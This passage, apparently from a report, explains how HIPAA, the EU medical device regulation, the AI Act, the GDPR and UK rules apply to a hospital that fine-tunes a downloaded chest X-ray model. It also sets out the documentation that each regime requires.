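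Federal agencies review only a fraction of the medical AI that affects care, according to *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so states have begun to write their own rules. Every state introduced some AI legislation in 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order meant to undo most state AI laws and discourage new ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so a hospital still has to check the rules where it operates.

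A separate framework seems justified for models that hospitals retrain often, but being part of an academic medical centre is a poor test of which hospitals should qualify. A university hospital can lose track of a downloaded model as easily as a small hospital can. Gottlieb's proposal would protect patients better if it also required hospitals to record each version, test it locally before use and report serious errors to an outside body. A community hospital that met the same conditions would have a fair claim to qualify too.

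### HIPAA and the exported films

HIPAA applies to the example hospital's training data whether or not its model needs FDA clearance. According to HIT Consultant, any tool that handles protected health information is subject to OCR enforcement. Protected health information includes films, reports and other records that could identify a patient.

The hospital first needs a lawful reason to use the films. HIPAA lets hospitals use patient data for treatment and for their own operations, including quality improvement, without asking each patient. Research normally requires either the patient's written permission or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. Fine-tuning a model to shorten the hospital's own reading delays may count as operations, but the same work may be research if the team designs it to produce findings for others. The hospital should decide which applies before exporting the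 films, because a mistake could halt the work. Weill Cornell had to suspend its radiology research after staff put data into AI tools without permission.

Several duties apply to the export itself:

- **Access limits.** For uses other than treatment, staff may use only the minimum data necessary. The export account's access to the whole PACS is hard to justify under this rule. The hospital must also give each user a unique login.
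- **Audit.** The hospital must record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. This includes a research server that the IT department did not set up.
- **Risk analysis.** The hospital must assess the risks to all its electronic patient data, wherever it is. An assessment that covers the PACS but misses the export folder and the rented cloud disk is incomplete.
- **Suppliers.** A company that handles patient data for the hospital must sign a business associate agreement, which limits what it can do with the data. If that company hires another, it needs a similar agreement with the second company.

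The supplier rule applies to a company whose language model extracts labels from reports, if the reports still identify patients. A researcher who pastes those reports into a personal chatbot account bypasses the agreement the rule requires, even if the chatbot's company offers one to hospitals. The rule also covers a company that fine-tunes the chest X-ray model on its own computers.

HIPAA no longer applies to data once the hospital has properly de-identified it in one of two ways. The hospital can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, record numbers and all dates more precise than a year, provided it does not know that the remaining data could identify someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small.

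Removing the 18 types of identifier makes a model harder to test. Without the month, nobody can check that the test films came after the training films. The hospital must also group together all patients aged 90 or over, which hides differences within a group for whom models may work poorly. An expert may be able to approve a dataset that keeps more detail. Alternatively, the hospital can keep the dates and ages and continue to protect the films as patient data, which is simpler if the films never leave its systems.

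The list of 18 identifiers includes biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints. It does not include ribs by name, although Packhäuser and colleagues showed that a network can use ribs to match two films of the same person. A hospital that shares films should therefore ask its expert to consider this kind of matching.

The security rule, which predates modern AI, also leaves hospitals some choice. It requires access controls, audit and risk analysis, but other measures, including encryption and a procedure for closing accounts when employees leave, are "addressable". A hospital must adopt an addressable measure if it is reasonable, or else record why it is not and use a suitable alternative. There is probably no good reason to leave the data scientist's export account open after they leave the hospital.

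In January 2025 the health department proposed to replace most of this flexibility with firm requirements. Hospitals would have to encrypt patient data, require a second proof of identity at login, divide their networks into sections and keep an inventory of their technology. They would also have to scan for vulnerabilities at least every six months and have someone try to break into their systems every year. The department estimated that this would cost the affected organisations about $9 billion in the first year, and hospital groups objected.

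In the proposal, the department also wrote that HIPAA protects patient data in AI training sets, prediction models and algorithm data that a hospital maintains. This supports treating the thirty saved versions with the same care as the films, though it does not establish that every set of fine-tuned weights contains patient data.

A proposed rule is not binding until the department issues it in final form, so a hospital must meet the existing requirements in the meantime. It should check the Federal Register for a final rule before it budgets for the proposed ones.

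## European and British rules for a hospital that changes a model

In the European Union, a hospital that fine-tunes a chest X-ray model and uses it on patients can become the model's manufacturer under medical device law and its provider under the AI Act. It is also the controller of the patient data it trains on, so it decides how the data is used and is responsible for that use. These roles come from separate laws, so a hospital can have one without the others.

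### When a hospital becomes the manufacturer

The EU treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis. Most AI devices fall into class IIa or higher, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of representatives from every member state (MDCG, 2025). A company selling such a device must have it checked by a notified body, an independent organisation with government authority to assess products. The company can then add the CE mark, which shows that the product meets EU rules.

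If a hospital follows the instructions for a CE-marked product, the manufacturer remains responsible for its design. Article 16 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the European Union's main medical device law, imposes the manufacturer's obligations on someone who changes a marketed device's intended purpose or modifies the device in a way that may affect its compliance. Fine-tuning changes the weights that the manufacturer tested, so it could easily affect compliance.

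Article 5(5) of the same law gives hospitals a lighter option. It exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself from most of the regulation, including assessment by a notified body. MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) explains that making a device can include modifying an existing one to create a new one. A hospital can also build an in-house device from a research-only product. The example hospital could therefore use the exemption for its downloaded research model, but it would have to meet these conditions:

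- It keeps the device within its own legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under a suitable quality management system.
- It justifies in writing why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' specific needs well enough.
- It documents the device's design, production, performance and purpose, and follows that documentation.
- It publishes a declaration identifying the device and any safety requirements that the device does not fully meet.
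- It gives the national regulator information on request.
- It reviews experience with the device and corrects faults.

The device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the regulation, which include protection against unauthorised access. The hospital cannot make devices on an industrial scale, a term the law does not define. Member states can restrict particular types of in-house device.

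The condition about the market may be the hardest to meet for a chest X-ray model, because companies already sell CE-marked products for common findings. Under MDCG guidance, a hospital cannot justify making its own device purely on financial grounds. It can cite a need for better performance, or for a device that suits patients existing products do not cover, such as children.

Suppose the example hospital compares its model with a CE-marked product on the month's 30 collapsed lungs. The product detects 24, and the hospital's model detects those 24 and three more. If the two were equally good, all three disagreements would still favour the same model a quarter of the time by chance, so the hospital would need several more months of films to justify its model on performance alone.

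If an equivalent product reaches the market later, the original justification stays valid, but the hospital has to review it. If the new product is at least as good and meets the patients' needs, MDCG expects the hospital to begin switching to it.

The rule about legal entities also means that hospitals can share an in-house model only if they belong to the same legal entity, though they can be at different sites. Letting a separate hospital query the model through an interface would probably end the exemption, although it protects the weights better than sending them. The example hospital could still run the model itself and share the results.

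### Who becomes the provider under the AI Act

The AI Act puts most duties on the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body.

Under Article 25, a hospital becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the check that the product meets the rules) and it affects compliance or changes the purpose the provider had assessed.

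Retraining that the manufacturer planned and the notified body reviewed is not a substantial modification. This exemption does not cover independent fine-tuning by a hospital. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on how large a change must be to count as substantial, so it is unclear whether a small LoRA adapter qualifies.

A provider of a high-risk system has duties that cover many of the weaknesses in the example hospital's project:

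- **Data governance.** Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider also has to examine the data for bias. The law does not separate pre-training data from fine-tuning data, so a regulator could ask about both.
- **Record-keeping.** The system must automatically log events throughout its life. For a chest X-ray model, a useful log would show which version scored each film and when.
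- **Accuracy.** The provider must state how accurate the system is and make sure it performs consistently.
- **Cybersecurity.** Where appropriate, the provider must guard against altered training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

The AI Act mentions pre-trained components, which makes it more specific about provenance than the American law on software inventories. A provider would need some evidence that its base model was safe, but the Act does not specify which tests are enough.

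The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act. Under the amendment, AI products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products, can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This does not apply to medical devices, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover them.

The amendment also strengthens a new provider's right to help from the original provider, which must supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Lawyers could disagree about whether Microsoft's disclaimer about clinical use of MedImageInsight is clear enough.

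A provider must also have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model or other component for a high-risk system. People who release components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A university that releases a chest X-ray classifier under such a licence would therefore not have to give the hospital any documents. Some downloadable weights do not qualify because their licences allow only research.

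### Whether an in-house model is high-risk

In their 2025 answers, the MDCG and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board conclude that an in-house device that meets the conditions of Article 5(5) is not high-risk, because no notified body has to assess it. Other parts of the AI Act still apply, such as its bans on certain uses and the duty to support staff in learning about AI. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the answer the same way in *MDCG published new guidance on the interplay between the MDR & IVDR*, but makes an exception for in-house devices that a notified body has assessed.

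This reading is probably right, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law. The two groups have promised further guidance on in-house AI because of its possible risks.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a manufacturer cannot avoid high-risk status by choosing an assessment procedure without a notified body, where the law offers that choice. They do not discuss in-house devices. The same reasoning could arguably apply to a hospital that makes its own device, although the situations differ because the in-house exemption removes the requirement for assessment altogether.

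If a hospital fine-tunes a CE-marked product, the result may qualify as a new in-house device. That device would not be high-risk, so Article 25 would not make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system. But MDCG also says that a substantially modified high-risk device needs a new conformity assessment, even if the current deployer just continues to use it. MDCG does not explain in its 2025 answers how to reconcile these two positions.

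The AI Act separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, whether or not a notified body must assess them. The example hospital uses its model to move urgent X-rays up a reading list. In an emergency department, this can have a similar effect to deciding which patients to treat first, although the two are not the same. The hospital should get advice on whether its model falls into this category, even if it meets every in-house condition.

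The exemption also has a disadvantage for the hospital, because the new rights to suppliers' help apply only to providers of high-risk systems. A hospital whose model is not high-risk avoids most of a provider's duties but must negotiate with suppliers for the same documents.

### The timetable

The postponement that negotiators agreed in May 2026 took effect on 27 July, three days after the amendment appeared in the Official Journal. Earlier guidance, including MDCG's 2025 answers, still gives August 2027 as the start date for medical devices.

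| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where equivalent product law can replace AI Act duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the Act's listed uses, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

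A high-risk medical system in use before 2 August 2028 does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, unless the 2030 deadline applies to it. A hospital that retrains every few months should not rely on this exemption, because a new version could count as a significant change. A public hospital should also check whether it counts as a public authority, because the 2030 deadline would then apply.

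A separate proposal, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December, could change these duties again. It would simplify the device rules and loosen some of the in-house conditions, including the limit on transferring devices. It would also move medical devices to a different section of the AI Act's list of regulated products, where most high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Device law would have to supply any equivalent requirements.

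The proposal was still going through the EU's legislative process when *Medical devices simplifying the rules* (2026) appeared in March. In July, lawmakers made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices. A hospital should plan for the current rules until the EU adopts new ones.

### Patient data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not the model is a high-risk system. A hospital needs a legal basis for using the films and must also meet a further condition because they are health data. A public hospital might use its public task as the legal basis and healthcare management or research as the further condition. Some of these conditions depend on national law, so the same project may be lawful in one country and need extra approval in another.

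Much as under HIPAA, the hospital must limit the export account to the data it needs and have a contract with any company that labels reports or trains the model. It must also choose security measures that suit the risk, such as encryption and separating names from films, and test them regularly.

A hospital must carry out a data protection impact assessment to use health data on a large scale, and 20,000 films with their reports would very probably count as large-scale. The hospital must describe the project, judge the risks to patients and decide how to reduce them before it exports anything. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the data protection authority.

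The AI Act amendment helps with one part of local testing by allowing hospitals to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. The hospital must show that other data would not work, keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. Under this rule, the hospital could compare false alarms between ethnic groups itself but could not send patients' ethnicity to its supplier.

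In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on when a trained model is personal data. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, to the point of being insignificant, that someone could extract data about the people in the training set or obtain it through queries. When assessing these risks, regulators must consider all the means that the hospital or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

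A classifier behind an interface might meet this test, but an image generator that reproduces training films would not. The hospital would have to show that the risk is insignificant even for its most exposed patients, so it is safer to treat the thirty saved versions as personal data.

The opinion also applies to downloaded models. Before using one, a hospital should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it unlawfully, for example by checking where the data came from and whether a regulator has found a breach. If the developer has published nothing about its data, the hospital has little to assess.

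An attack can trigger several reporting duties at once. *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices* (Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen) describes how device law, privacy law and the EU's network security rules overlap. The GDPR normally requires a report within 72 hours of discovering a breach that puts people at risk. Unauthorised changes to patient data count as a breach, so a hospital may have to report altered labels even if nobody stole any X-rays. The newer network security directive, NIS 2, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident.

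### Hospital software in Britain

Great Britain kept an older set of medical device rules after leaving the EU, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces both. It has long held that Great Britain's device regulations do not cover a device that a hospital makes and uses only on its own patients, because the hospital does not place it on the market. The regulations would apply if the hospital gave the device to another legal entity.

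The British exemption is broader than the EU's because it does not require the hospital to show that no suitable product is on the market. In 2022 the government said it intended to add conditions for in-house devices, so a hospital should check the MHRA's current guidance before relying on the exemption.

NHS standards cover part of the gap in England. DCB0129 sets clinical safety requirements for organisations that make health software, and DCB0160 does so for those that use it. A hospital that adapts its own model would normally have to follow both. It needs a hazard log, a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. For the example hospital, one hazard would be that an X-ray showing a collapsed lung ends up at the bottom of the reading list.

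The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, with similar duties on legal basis, security and impact assessments. The EDPB's opinion does not bind British regulators, but the UK's privacy regulator also advises that some models contain personal data. NHS organisations must also complete the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, an annual assessment of how they protect data. Doctors have a separate duty of confidentiality, so research on identifiable X-rays without consent normally needs special approval.

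More changes may follow. The MHRA set up a National Commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare, and its call for evidence received 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents thought the current framework was insufficient. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure does not represent everyone in healthcare.

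The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. They include a staged rollout of new AI tools and continuous monitoring, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* also lists public access to safety information and stronger enforcement powers. The government and the MHRA still have to decide which recommendations to adopt.

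The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, asked for clearer rules on when AI work counts as research (HRA (2026)). Such rules would help the example hospital, because a silent run could be a routine check of a new tool, a research study or both, and the required approvals differ.

### The example hospital's paperwork

The table covers a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded research model and uses it only on its own patients. In the UK column, the hospital is in England.

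| Document | EU | UK | Does it need the supplier's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification for not buying an existing product | Required | Not under the MHRA's long-standing position | No |
| Technical documentation | Required | Needed to support the safety case | Yes, for the base model's design and training data |
| Risk file, or safety case and hazard log | Required | Required | Partly, for known failures |
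| Quality procedures and version records | Required | Needed to support the safety case | Partly, to identify the base model |
| Local test report | Needed to show performance | Needed to support the safety case | No |
| Public declaration | Required | Not under the MHRA's long-standing position | Partly, because it relies on the technical documentation |
| Note on the model's AI Act status | Advisable | Not needed | Usually no |
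| Data protection impact assessment | Required | Required | Partly, for the base model's risks |
| Assessment of whether the weights are personal data | Needed to treat them as anonymous | Advisable | Partly, to judge whether the base model is trustworthy |
| Contracts with companies that handle patient data | Required | Required | Yes, each company must sign |
| Data Security and Protection Toolkit | Not needed | Required | Partly, for suppliers' security |

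The technical documentation would be the hardest requirement to meet. MDCG's 2023 guidance suggests describing the raw materials and how the hospital controls its suppliers. For a fine-tuned model, the raw materials are the base model and the X-rays used to fine-tune it. The hospital can describe its own 20,000 X-rays in detail, but it cannot reconstruct the supplier's training data from the base model's weights.

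If the supplier will not answer, an EU hospital can state in its public declaration which safety requirements it does not fully meet and why. Missing information about the base model would be a weak reason when documented alternatives exist. The hospital could choose one of those models, get its supplier's documents, and repeat the fine-tuning and testing before using the new version.
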